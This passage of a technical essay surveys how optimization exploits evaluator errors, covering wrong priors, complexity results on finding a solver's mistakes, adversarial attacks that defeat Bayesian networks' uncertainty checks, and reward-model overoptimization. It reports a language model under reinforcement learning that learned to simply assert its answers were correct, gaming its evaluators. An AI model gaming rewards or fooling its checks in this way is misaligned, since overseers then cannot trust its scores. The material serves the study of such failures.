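Errors in both directions give only partial protection. If the evaluator gives half of the failure set a 10 and the other half a −10, the average error is zero, but the optimizer still picks a failure 39% of the time with 10,000 candidates and 99% of the time with 100,000. For a guardrail like the one in the lever game, the dangerous errors are those that lower the estimated risk.

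An experiment by Wachi and colleagues shows that selection can make errors more or less common, depending on how the reward model ranks them. They generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts, discarded those that failed an automatic check, and ranked the rest with a reward model. A separate classifier identified remaining answers that should have failed the check. The top-ranked answer was one of these errors 9.1% of the time with one candidate and 13.4% of the time with 256. When they changed only the reward model, the rate with 256 candidates fell to 6.8%. The errors were as common among the candidates as before, but the new model tended to rank them lower.

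### Selection under a wrong prior

The same thing can happen when the calculation is exact but the prior is wrong. Suppose a test measures each design's value with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. The company believes that the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, so its evaluator correctly applies Bayes' rule and halves each result to get a score. In fact the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the evaluator should have multiplied each result by 0.2. For a random design this makes no difference on average, because its score and its value both average zero. The highest-scoring of 10,000 designs has an average score of 2.15 but an average value of only 0.86.

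A wrong prior can be hard to detect from individual cases. Senn's 2008 paper considers a class of similar drugs in which the best result is 3 and the others average 1. Priors that agree about any one drug considered alone can disagree about the expected effect of the best-performing drug. That effect is 2 if the drugs' true effects are independent, and about 1.0 if there are 100 drugs and all have the same effect. It can be above 2 if the drugs are only loosely related. In a comment on Senn's 2013 post, Dawid warned that choosing what to study by some kind of optimization can enormously increase the sensitivity of Bayesian inference to the prior.

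Abram Demski makes a broader case in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a response to Stuart Armstrong's argument that a system can avoid Goodhart's law by representing its uncertainty about what people value. Each hypothesis is a possible account of what people want. Demski objects that a weighted average of roughly correct measures is itself only roughly correct, so if such measures are unsafe to optimize, the average is too. The average may withstand more search before it fails, but Demski sees no reason to think it would withstand unlimited search.

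Averaging also doesn't guarantee that the true hypothesis has much influence. Suppose it has a posterior probability of 40%. A design worth 0 under it and 100 under all the others has an expected value of 60, and beats a design worth 55 under every hypothesis. Demski's first estimate is that a hypothesis needs a weight above one half to guarantee it any consideration. Choosing the first design is a reasonable gamble if the probabilities are right, and the proof at the start of this section then applies, but if they are wrong, the search will favor designs that score well because of the error.

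Demski suggests addressing ordinary disappointment with *calibration*, which means that nobody can improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering them. In the example with the wrong prior, a calibrated evaluator would learn from past winners that their true values are only 40% of their scores, and would correct for this. But calibration comes from experience, and a large search produces scores higher than any the evaluator has seen before.

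Armstrong replied that the set must include the true hypothesis, but that this is achievable if one defines people's preferences as the output of a specified procedure and considers a large enough set of possible outputs. Armstrong also rejected the one-half threshold as a general rule because it assumes that value is roughly proportional to resources. If losing any one important thing would be a disaster, and the system knows this, it will avoid designs that completely sacrifice one for the rest. Demski agreed that some further assumption is necessary but was reluctant to make one about resources, and hoped instead that plausible hypotheses would mostly agree because they all have to fit the same data. Demski doubted that this would be enough. Armstrong thought they agreed that such extra information reduces the problem and that it was unclear whether anything eliminates it.

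An evaluator could also account for uncertainty about its own calculation errors. In the failure-set example, an evaluator with an accurate model of its errors would treat a score of 10 as a sign of failure, lower it to 0, and choose the best of the other designs. But that model must cover errors that 10,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing. If the model is wrong, or the evaluator can only approximate the corrected posterior, the optimizer will favour the candidates for which the correction fails.

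## How an optimizer can reach the hard inputs

An optimizer that draws n designs at random and keeps the best one raises the probability of any design by at most a factor of n. If the failure set has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this search has almost no chance of finding it for any feasible n. But a program can also calculate where an evaluator fails, and theorists have proved several results about how much computation that takes.

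### Failures with short descriptions

The universal distribution gives each string a probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Li and Vitányi (1992) proved in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that an algorithm's average running time under this distribution matches its worst-case running time, up to a constant factor.

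Bogdanov and Trevisan give a version of the proof for wrong answers instead of slow ones. Suppose an efficient algorithm for some yes-or-no problem is wrong with probability at most 1/n³ on n-bit strings from the universal distribution. If it is wrong on any n-bit string, a program can find the first one by going through all 2ⁿ strings in alphabetical order and comparing the algorithm's answers with the right ones, which it works out by brute force. The program may take an astronomically long time, but it is short. Apart from a fixed amount of code, it contains only the number n, which takes about log n + 2 log log n bits to write down. The first failing string therefore has a probability of at least a constant times

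1 / (n (log n)²)

For large n this is more than 1/n³, which contradicts the assumption. So the algorithm can be wrong on only finitely many strings, and a lookup table could correct those.

The constant depends on the algorithm's length, because the program's fixed code includes the algorithm. If the algorithm is m bits long, the constant contains a factor of 2^(−m). For a 1,000-bit algorithm, the contradiction appears only for strings longer than about 10¹⁵³ bits, and a large neural network has billions of bits. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an evaluator of realistic size would fail noticeably often on inputs of realistic size.

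An optimizer couldn't draw its candidates from the universal distribution. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so any efficient sampler must give at least one of them a probability of 2⁻ⁿ or less. A short program can find the first such string by running the sampler with every possible setting of its random bits, which takes exponential time. That string therefore has a fairly high probability under the universal distribution, but the sampler almost never produces it.

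### Computational depth

Strings like this are hard to reach because their short programs are slow. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006), in *Computational Depth*, introduced a way to measure this. For a time limit t, the *computational depth* of a string x is

Kᵗ(x) − K(x)

where K(x) and Kᵗ(x) are, as before, the lengths of the shortest program for x without and with the time limit. A string of a thousand zeros has a depth near zero, because a short program prints it quickly. So does a typical random string, which has no short program at all. For an example of a deep string, take a sampler that runs random programs for up to t steps, and find the first 1,000-bit string that it almost never prints. No short program can print this string within t steps, or the sampler would print it more often. If the slow program that finds it is 300 bits long, its depth is about 700.

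Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, used depth to describe how long a problem can take in the worst case if it is easy on average for every samplable distribution. Under a strong assumption about replacing random bits with deterministic computation, a problem is easy in this sense exactly when an algorithm can solve it on every input x of length n in time

2^(c · (Kᵗ(x) − K(x) + log n))

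where t is a polynomial and c is a constant. As Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain, later work removed the assumption by allowing the fast programs to use random bits.

The proof is a counting argument that uses a time-limited version of the universal distribution, in which a string has probability about 2⁻ʲ if its shortest fast program is j bits long. Suppose an algorithm is fast on average under this distribution, and group together the n-bit strings that have the same j and on which the algorithm takes about 2ⁱ steps. By Levin's definition of "easy on average", the group has total probability at most about 2^(−εi), for some constant ε, so it has at most about 2^(j − εi) members. A program can produce any member from a description of the group and the member's position in it, which together take about j − εi bits. This program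 is slow, but it is about εi bits shorter than any fast one. Every input on which the algorithm is slow is therefore deep.

Deep inputs also take a long time to produce. If a sampler runs for T steps and prints x with probability δ, then x has a fast program of about log(1/δ) bits plus a term proportional to log T. An output can be deep only if it also has a much shorter program, and such outputs are rare. The probability of printing a string with a program more than s bits shorter than log(1/δ) is at most 2^(−s), which is about one in a trillion for s = 40.

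An optimizer is also a sampler, and its T includes all its calls to the evaluator. Doubling its running time lets it reach strings that are only a few bits deeper. Therefore, if the evaluator's problem is easy on every samplable distribution, an evaluator with enough time can handle nearly every input a polynomial-time optimizer produces. But c depends on the time limit t, so the evaluator may need more time when the optimizer is slower. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an evaluator with a fixed deadline can handle these inputs.

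If one-way functions exist, NP-complete problems such as SAT are hard on some samplable distributions, and the hard inputs don't have to be deep. A supplier can produce a hard input by picking a random s, running a one-way function f once, and submitting f(s).

### Finding a solver's mistakes

In *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) proved that an adversary can find hard inputs for a solver whose code and deadline are already fixed. If an efficient SAT solver is not always right, an adversary who has its code can efficiently write at most three formulas, at least one of which the solver gets wrong.

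One can use a solver B to look for its own mistakes by writing the statement "B is wrong about some formula of length n" as a formula and running B on it. If the statement is true and B returns "no", B is wrong about this formula. If B returns "yes", further queries to B might reveal which formula of length n it gets wrong.

This doesn't quite work, because B might be wrong only about unsatisfiable formulas. For example, a solver that always answers "yes" makes mistakes only on those. Nobody knows a quick way to check that a formula is unsatisfiable, so nobody knows how to turn the statement into a SAT formula of reasonable size.

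Gutfreund and colleagues avoid this problem with a search procedure, S, that uses B to look for a satisfying assignment. S first runs B on the whole formula and answers "no" if B does. If B answers "yes", S sets the first variable to 0 and then to 1, and runs B on both resulting formulas. It keeps a value for which B still answers "yes" and goes on to the next variable.

Two things can go wrong. B may answer "yes" to a formula but "no" to both of the versions with the next variable filled in. Suppose it does this for the earlier example,

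(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

with x₁ set to 0 and to 1. A formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the two versions is, so the three answers can't all be right. S then reports an error and prints all three formulas. (Here B is wrong about both shorter ones.) The other possibility is that S fills in every variable but the finished assignment doesn't satisfy the formula. B has then answered "yes" to a formula that is plainly false, and S prints that one.

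S answers "yes" only when it has found a satisfying assignment, so it can be wrong only by missing a satisfiable formula. Now consider the statement

"Some formula of length n is satisfiable, but S does not answer 'yes' to it."

Anyone who has the formula x and a satisfying assignment can easily check this one by substituting the assignment into x and then running S on x, which is quick because B is quick. The standard construction from the Cook–Levin theorem turns this check into a SAT formula Φ, whose variables encode x, the satisfying assignment and the steps of the computation.

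Suppose S misses some satisfiable formula of length n. Then Φ is satisfiable. The finder runs S on Φ, and there are three cases.

If S reports an error, it prints at most three formulas, and B is wrong about at least one of them.

If S answers "no", then B answered "no" to Φ. Since Φ is satisfiable, B is wrong about Φ.

If S answers "yes", it has found a satisfying assignment for Φ, and that assignment contains a satisfiable formula x to which S does not answer "yes". The finder then runs S on x. Either S reports an error and prints at most three formulas, or B has answered "no" to x, which is wrong because x is satisfiable.

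A better solver is more useful to the finder. If the solver is good enough to satisfy Φ, it supplies a formula that its own search fails to solve. A weaker solver fails on Φ or gives inconsistent answers along the way.

To get a distribution of hard inputs, Gutfreund and colleagues collect all the formulas of a given length that the finder prints. There are at most six, because Φ is longer than n, so formulas of the same length can come from two runs. For infinitely many lengths, B is wrong with probability at least one sixth on a formula picked at random from this set.

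The distribution result assumes that P ≠ NP, but the finder only needs a solver that makes mistakes. If P = NP, a finder could use a perfect solver to search for formulas that the imperfect solver gets wrong. Imperfect solvers might well remain in use even then because, as Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) points out, a proof that P = NP would not necessarily provide a method fast enough to be practical.

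### From SAT solvers to posteriors

The theorem also applies to posterior approximators, because the procedure in Dagum and Luby's proof turns an approximator into a SAT solver. The procedure builds a Bayesian network from the formula, sets the variables one at a time using an estimated posterior for each, and checks whether the finished assignment satisfies the formula.

This solver outputs "yes" only when it has a satisfying assignment, so the finder no longer needs S. Let Φ now be the formula for "this solver misses some satisfiable formula of length n". The finder runs the solver on Φ. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, that assignment contains a satisfiable formula that the solver misses. If the solver finds none but Φ is satisfiable, the solver has missed Φ itself.

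In both cases the finder has a satisfiable formula that the procedure failed to solve, so at some point the procedure set a variable to a value that no remaining solution has. The exact posterior at that point was 0 or 1, and the estimate was on the wrong side of 0.5. The finder may not be able to tell when this happened, but the procedure makes only one estimate per variable, so the finder can list all the networks from that run. The approximator is off by 0.5 or more on at least one of them. This error is purely computational, because the network itself defines the exact posterior.

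The list can also include overrated designs. Suppose each network has two designs, one worth 100 if the variable is 1 and the other worth 100 if it is 0, with each worth nothing otherwise. If the evaluator's scores for the two designs add up to 100, at least one design on the list has an exact score of 0 but gets 50 or more from the evaluator.

The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis does not remove these failures, because the theorem about hard distributions assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves SAT. OpenAI's algorithm does not run in polynomial time, as Root.cz notes. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the algorithm also counts satisfying assignments exactly for formulas with a fixed number of variables per clause. It could therefore compute exact posteriors for networks built from 3-SAT formulas in less than exponential time.

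### Randomized and unknown solvers

Many approximators make random choices, so the same input can produce different answers. Gutfreund and colleagues extend the theorem to randomized solvers by running the solver n² times, taking a majority vote and then fixing all the random bits. For nearly every choice of bits, the resulting deterministic solver agrees with the randomized one on every formula of length n where the randomized one gives one answer clearly more often than the other. If neither answer is clearly more common, that also counts as a failure in the proof.

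The finder now succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/n, again for infinitely many lengths. This version assumes that SAT has no efficient randomized algorithm that never wrongly answers "yes" and usually recognizes satisfiable formulas. On the resulting distribution, the solver is wrong at least 3% of the time. This figure comes from multiplying the probabilities that the bad formula has the length in question (about one half), that it is picked from the list (at least one sixth), and that the solver is wrong about it (49%). Fresh random numbers therefore don't protect a Markov chain sampler from an adversary who has its code.

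An adversary who doesn't have the solver's code can use a fixed distribution instead. To generate an input of length n, a program randomly picks one of the first k programs in a list of all possible programs, runs it for n^(log n) steps and prints the result. The number k grows slowly with n. Every solver has a finder in the list, so once k is large enough, this procedure picks that finder with probability 1/k. If k = 30 and the solver is wrong on 3% of the finder's inputs, it is wrong on at least one in a thousand inputs from this distribution. The same distribution works against every efficient solver, and for every NP-complete problem.

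But n^(log n) grows faster than any polynomial, and for n = 1,000 it is about 10³⁰ steps. k also has to be huge before the guarantee applies. A finder contains the code of its solver, so the finder for a 1,000-bit solver could be around number 10³⁰¹ in the list. The constant in the universal distribution theorem has the same problem.

*New connections between derandomization, worst-case complexity and average-case complexity* (Gutfreund and Ta-Shma, 2006) obtains a much simpler distribution, in which every string of a given length is equally likely. The result needs an extra assumption about reducing the use of randomness, and the hard problem lies slightly outside NP. Nobody has yet proved, assuming only that NP is hard in the worst case, that a single polynomial-time distribution defeats every efficient solver for some NP problem. Such a proof would rule out Heuristica.

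### What the theorem requires of an optimizer

Gutfreund and Ta-Shma describe the situation as a game. One player chooses an algorithm, and the other chooses a distribution of inputs and wins if the algorithm often fails on it. A problem is hard on average if the distribution player can win even when moving first. The theorem about the three formulas shows that this player can win when moving second.

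When a company finishes its evaluator and then runs an optimizer against it, the optimizer chooses the distribution of inputs after the evaluator is fixed. This makes Gutfreund and colleagues' theorem more relevant to the company than the open question about Heuristica. In Heuristica, each samplable distribution has an algorithm that does well on it, but a different distribution may need a different algorithm. Gutfreund and colleagues also consider Super-Heuristica, a world where NP is hard in the worst case but a single efficient algorithm does well on every samplable distribution. Their theorem shows that this world can't exist. An evaluator tuned to the engineers' designs may therefore need replacing when the optimizer changes the mix of designs, even if inference is easy on average for each mix.

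An optimizer would need more time than the evaluator to carry out the finder's procedure. If the solver takes about nᵃ steps on a formula of length n, the finder takes about

n^(d·a²)

steps, where d is a constant. The square comes from running the solver on Φ, which describes a computation of about nᵃ steps and so has a length that is polynomial in nᵃ. Raising that length to the power a gives an exponent proportional to a². Even if d were only 1, a solver that takes n² steps would need a million steps on a formula of length 1,000, and its finder would need a trillion. At a billion steps per second, that is a millisecond against 17 minutes. For a solver that takes n³ steps, it is one second against about 30 billion years.

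In cryptography, by contrast, a generator that starts with the answer can produce instances that defeat algorithms with far more running time. The finder for SAT solvers doesn't start with an answer, and it often can't identify which of its three formulas the solver gets wrong. Gutfreund and colleagues therefore asked for a "dream-breaker", a procedure that outputs a satisfiable formula the solver misses together with a satisfying assignment, so that anyone can verify the failure. They noted that dream-breakers exist if one-way functions do, and left open whether worst-case hardness is enough. *Hard Instances for Satisfiability and Quasi-one-way Functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2010) showed that it is enough for SAT to be hard in the worst case for randomized algorithms.

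The finder also needs the solver's code to write Φ. An optimizer usually receives only scores, although one that designs programs might have access to the evaluator's source code. Gutfreund and colleagues mention a 2006 result by Albert Atserias that weakens the requirement for code. For solvers that are small circuits, Atserias showed how to generate hard formulas by running the circuit on chosen inputs, without looking inside it. So hiding the evaluator's code may not keep its failures secret from a searcher that can submit any number of candidates.

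The guarantee for infinitely many lengths allows for solvers that are perfect at some lengths. The proof also shows that the finder succeeds at every n for which S misses a satisfiable formula. But the failure it finds may be Φ or another formula of the same length. If the solver takes n² steps and n is 1,000, Φ would have more than a million symbols. If the company's format for designs can't hold that many, the finder might print only failures that nobody could submit.

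An optimizer's ability to reach the hard inputs depends on how candidates enter the inference. If the candidate is a program that the evaluator analyses as a new model, it can contain almost any formula. A long report used as evidence could also encode one if the evaluator's model is rich enough. If the candidate is only a query to a posterior that the company computed in advance, the theorem applies only if answering the query is as hard as SAT. The theorem doesn't apply to an evaluator that does exact inference in a network of low treewidth, because no candidate can make the calculation go wrong.

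The biggest difference between the finder and an ordinary optimizer is that the finder searches for any mistake, while the optimizer searches for a high score. The formulas the finder prints may describe only the solver's own computation. The optimizer reaches a mistake only if the mistake raises the score and the search has some way of getting there. It might get there by chance, or by learning from earlier scores which features the evaluator overrates, without computing anything like Φ. The theorem doesn't establish how likely that is for an optimizer that proposes bridge designs or drug molecules.

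## Experiments on Bayesian neural networks and reward-model ensembles

Most experiments on how easily a search can find an evaluator's mistakes use neural networks. An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights, the numbers that determine its output. A *Bayesian neural network* starts with a prior over the weights, and Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior once there are training data. Its prediction is an average over that posterior:

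P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, w) · P(w | D) dw

Each setting of the weights w is a hypothesis, D is the training data, x is a new input such as an image, and y is its label.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) is a Markov chain method that uses the slope of the posterior to make longer moves than a random walk. Given enough steps, its samples come from the exact posterior, so researchers treat it as the gold standard. However, it is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights. *Variational inference* picks a simple family of distributions, such as an independent bell curve for each weight, and finds the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. If no member matches the posterior, running the method longer doesn't remove the error. *Dropout* randomly switches off parts of an ordinary network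 and averages the predictions of many of the resulting networks, which amounts to a crude form of variational inference.

All these methods finish before the new input arrives, so the candidate is a query to a fixed posterior.

### Following the gradient to an error

An *adversarial example* is an input that looks normal but that a network misclassifies because somebody has changed it slightly. The usual way to find one is to compute the gradient of the network's loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, with respect to every pixel. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) then moves each pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

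x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and recomputes the gradient each time, keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. Against a Bayesian network, the attacker uses the loss of the averaged prediction.

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a score. Suppose an image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and changing any pixel raises or lowers the score by 0.01 times the size of the change. Moving every pixel by 0.1 in the right direction raises the score by 0.78. Choosing the directions at random typically changes the score by only 0.03, and the best of 10,000 random attempts raises it by only about 0.11. A random search would find all 784 correct directions about once in 10²³⁶ attempts, while the gradient gives them in one calculation.

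An optimizer that receives only scores can still estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the score changes. With two queries per pixel, that takes 1,568 queries for this image.

### Why averaging might help

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, gave a mathematical reason to expect Bayesian networks to resist such attacks. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, like a thin surface within it. If a network makes no errors anywhere on the surface, the loss is flat along it, so any gradient must point away from it. But the training data don't determine what the network does off the surface. For every network that slopes one way there, some infinitely wide network fits the data equally well and slopes the opposite way, so averaging over both might leave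 no slope.

The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network with independent bell-curve priors on its weights behaves like a Gaussian process, a simpler model whose average prediction has the form

m(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ, the numbers aᵢ depend only on the training data, and K measures how similar two inputs are. In the simplest case, K is some function g of the dot product x · xᵢ. The slope of m in a direction v is then

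Σ aᵢ g′(x · xᵢ) (v · xᵢ)

If all the data lie in a subspace and v is perpendicular to it, every v · xᵢ is zero and so is the slope. For example, v might be a change to a corner pixel that is black in every training image.

Bortolussi and colleagues tested this on data along a line in the plane. For a network with 512 hidden units, the average slope perpendicular to the line was 0.013 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.123 with ordinary training.

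The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, data in a flat subspace and an average over the exact posterior. It also covers only the gradient at points on the data surface, where the slopes of different networks cancel on average even though individual networks remain vulnerable. Bortolussi and colleagues note that FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny nonzero slope could be enough for an attack. In their experiments, Bayesian networks were still harder to attack. With ε = 0.1 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, PGD failed on 86% of images for a network sampled by HMC, 51% with variational inference and 33% with ordinary training. An attack that estimated gradients from queries was also less effective against the Bayesian networks.

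### The claim under stronger attacks

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the public code behind several claims of this kind and found mistakes that had weakened the attacks. Correcting them lowered an HMC network's accuracy on MNIST under PGD from the reported 97.0% to 2.19%, and lowered the accuracy for variational inference from 93.8% to 0.07%.

One mistake, made in all the earlier studies that Feng and colleagues examined, was to apply the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Standard attack software takes raw scores and applies softmax itself, but a Bayesian network's output is already an average of probabilities. The second softmax makes these probabilities more even, which weakens the attack. If the network gives one of the ten digits a probability of 1, for example, the second softmax reduces it to 0.23.

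The code behind the 97.0% figure also averaged the gradients of the individual networks instead of taking the gradient for their averaged prediction. Very large raw scores then caused numerical overflow, and for many images the computed gradient was exactly zero. A zero gradient gives the attack no direction to follow, so the network appears to resist it. In another study, the attack used the gradient of a single randomly chosen network and a step size of at least 10,000, although no pixel could change by more than 0.3.

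A separate study had reported that the network's uncertainty could reveal adversarial images. Its code mistakenly clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1 in the noisy images used for comparison, although the values ran from 0 to 255. This made the noisy images nearly identical to one another and the detector look better than it was. After Feng and colleagues fixed this and other errors, detection was no better than chance.

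They also trained their own networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The networks for the first two datasets had four layers, and those for CIFAR-10 were larger. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the usual sizes in this field. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after 40 steps of PGD.

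| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.3 → 6.7 | not tested |
| Dropout | 99.4 → 0.5 | 93.0 → 5.4 | 94.1 → 4.2 |
| Variational inference over weights | 99.2 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 94.8 → 5.3 |
| Variational inference over functions | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 93.5 → 5.2 |
| Ordinary training | 99.3 → 1.1 | 92.3 → 8.0 | 93.5 → 4.7 |

Random guessing would get 10% right. Feng and colleagues also saw no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks under smaller attacks. They don't dispute the theorem but conclude that it doesn't explain how real networks behave. None of these networks had been trained on attacked images, and such training can make a network harder to attack.

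An evaluator could still be safe if its wrong answers came with high uncertainty, because the company could reject those candidates. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected the most uncertain predictions. They then averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If every attacked image is misclassified and every clean one is classified correctly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one scores 50%, and one that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

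A two-stage attack first makes the prediction wrong and then lowers its uncertainty. Under this attack, HMC scored 60% on MNIST, dropout 27%, and the two kinds of variational inference 20% and 18%. On FashionMNIST, HMC scored 41% and the others between 24% and 29%. The approximate methods did worse than random because they rejected clean images before attacked ones. Random noise of a similar size caused almost no trouble (HMC scored 99.95% on MNIST with half the images noisy), so a test with random noise would not have revealed the problem.

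HMC's better scores suggest that more accurate inference helps with detection, but its accuracy on attacked images collapsed like that of the other methods. If its samples were close to the exact posterior, the exact posterior is also wrong about those images, and the error comes from the prior, the network's design or the training data. This is plausible because the prior, an independent Gaussian on each weight, is chosen for convenience and not to express beliefs about handwriting.

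But the samples may not have been close to the exact posterior. The network had about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100. A run this short may not have converged, and nobody can compute the exact posterior to check. The failure could therefore come from limited computation, a wrong prior or model, or both. To separate these causes, researchers need a problem whose true model they know, as they do for some error-correcting codes.

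### Attacks on expected value and uncertainty

A misclassified digit is some distance from the company's problem, because the optimizer there is looking for a high expected value. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed attacks on exactly this kind of score. The attacker has a target G and looks for a nearby input x′ that minimizes

( E[g(x′, y) | D] − G )²

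Here g can be any function of the input and the outcome, such as the outcome's value. The gradient is a product of two averages over the posterior. Arce and colleagues estimate each average from a separate random sample, because using the same sample for both would bias the gradient estimate.

The main example is a winery that reports 11 chemical measurements of a wine to a rating agency. The agency predicts the wine's quality with a Bayesian neural network that has only three hidden units and is sampled with a self-tuning version of HMC. With honest measurements, the expected profit is about 1.4. Changing the reported measurements by a total length of 0.5 raises it to the winery's target of 3.

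A second attack searches for an input whose whole predicted distribution is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to one the attacker chooses. The winery chose a distribution with twice the original predicted quality and four times the variance. A change of length 0.7 to the input raised the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeds 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9.

The same methods can make a network's uncertainty useless as a warning. Arce and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits using variational inference, then gave it pictures of the letters A to J. Without an attack, its predictions were much more uncertain for the letters than for the digits, as they should be. Changes of length 0.5 to the digits made their predictions so uncertain that uncertainty no longer helped to identify letters. Changes of the same size to the letters lowered their uncertainty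 enough to nearly remove the difference, although uncertainty was harder to lower than to raise.

The attacker didn't need to know much about the evaluator. Arce and colleagues designed some of the wine attacks against a network with a different structure, and these worked almost as well on the real network as attacks designed with full knowledge of it. An attacker with a third of the training data missed the target of 3 by 0.73 on average, and one who knew only the seven most informative measurements missed by 0.43. An optimizer might therefore find an evaluator's weaknesses by attacking a substitute.

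Arce and colleagues also attacked linear regression models, for which Bayes' rule has an exact solution. On a dataset of California house prices, the typical gap between the prediction and the attacker's target fell from 2.27 to 0.36 with an input change of length 0.2, and to 0.025 with a change of length 0.5. Because the posterior was exact, limited computation can't explain the attack's success.

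The posterior may still have been right, because the prediction might be correct for a wine that really had the declared measurements. The agency is misled because the measurements are false. The company faces the same problem if the optimizer can change a design's description without changing the design. If the optimizer changes the design itself, a higher score may mean a better design. The image experiments are different because an attacked 3 is still recognizably a 3, so the network's answer is wrong.

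### Reward models under selection

Reward models are closer to the evaluator in the running example, because people use them to choose among many candidates. Researchers usually train one on pairs of answers that people have compared. A common assumption is that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score that the model gives an answer. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time.

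The most common way to represent uncertainty about r is an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting weights or sometimes in their training data. Their average score is the estimate, and the spread of their scores shows how uncertain it is. The members can be viewed as a small, rough sample from a posterior. Another option is the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the posterior's peak. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applied this method to a small set of added weights.

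The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment and provides the comparisons used to train smaller models. Researchers then select answers with a small model and score them with the gold one. The small model's score keeps rising, while the gold score typically rises and then falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used this setup to test ensembles, including cautious versions that subtract a penalty for disagreement between members or use the lowest member's score. The ensembles reduced overoptimization, but *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that they do not eliminate it. It also warns that all the members may make the same mistakes on answers unlike their training data.

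Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how a reward model handles unfamiliar inputs. *reWordBench* (2025) tested models that were among the best on a popular benchmark, where top accuracy was 95% or more, by changing the wording or format of the test items without changing which answer was better. In many cases accuracy fell below random guessing. The test did not involve searching for inputs with high scores, so such a search might find worse failures.

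A Bayesian reward model can help when answers are selected for their high scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared a Bayesian reward model with a standard one on 1,000 prompts, using each to choose the best of up to 405 answers per prompt. Of the three models tested, the standard one gave its chosen answers the highest scores, but those answers received the lowest scores from the gold model, which stands in for true quality. The Bayesian model's choices received the highest gold scores. The gold model is also a neural network, so this comparison can't reveal mistakes it shares with the other models.

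Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them. Only about 3% of the answers were correct, but 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Choosing the answer with the highest average score across all five models gave a correct answer for 12 problems, compared with 9 for the best single model. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, gave 13. With so few problems, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The full ensemble's advantage over the single models averaged 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

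Selection still improved quality in this experiment, from 3% to 10%, even though the ensemble missed most of the correct answers. A longer search might have reversed the trend. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so a curve that is still rising at 32 answers may peak at a larger n.

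Reinforcement learning can optimize a reward much further than choosing among 32 answers can, because it repeatedly changes the model that writes them. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on similar mathematics problems by asking an evaluator whether each answer was correct and using the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. When training continued far past that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic and often simply asserted that the answer must be correct.

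Averaging the judgments of four different language models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training. The model being trained had learned styles of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. These evaluators were prompted general language models, not trained reward models, and one of them was the model being trained, so the result may not apply exactly to reward-model ensembles. Still, it shows that a long enough search can find errors that several evaluators share.

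### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab explain why adding more members has limited value. Suppose each member's error is c + uⱼ, where c is the same for every member and the uⱼ are independent of c and of one another. With J members, the variance of the average error is

Var(c) + Var(u) / J

while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their average, is

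(J − 1)/J · Var(u)

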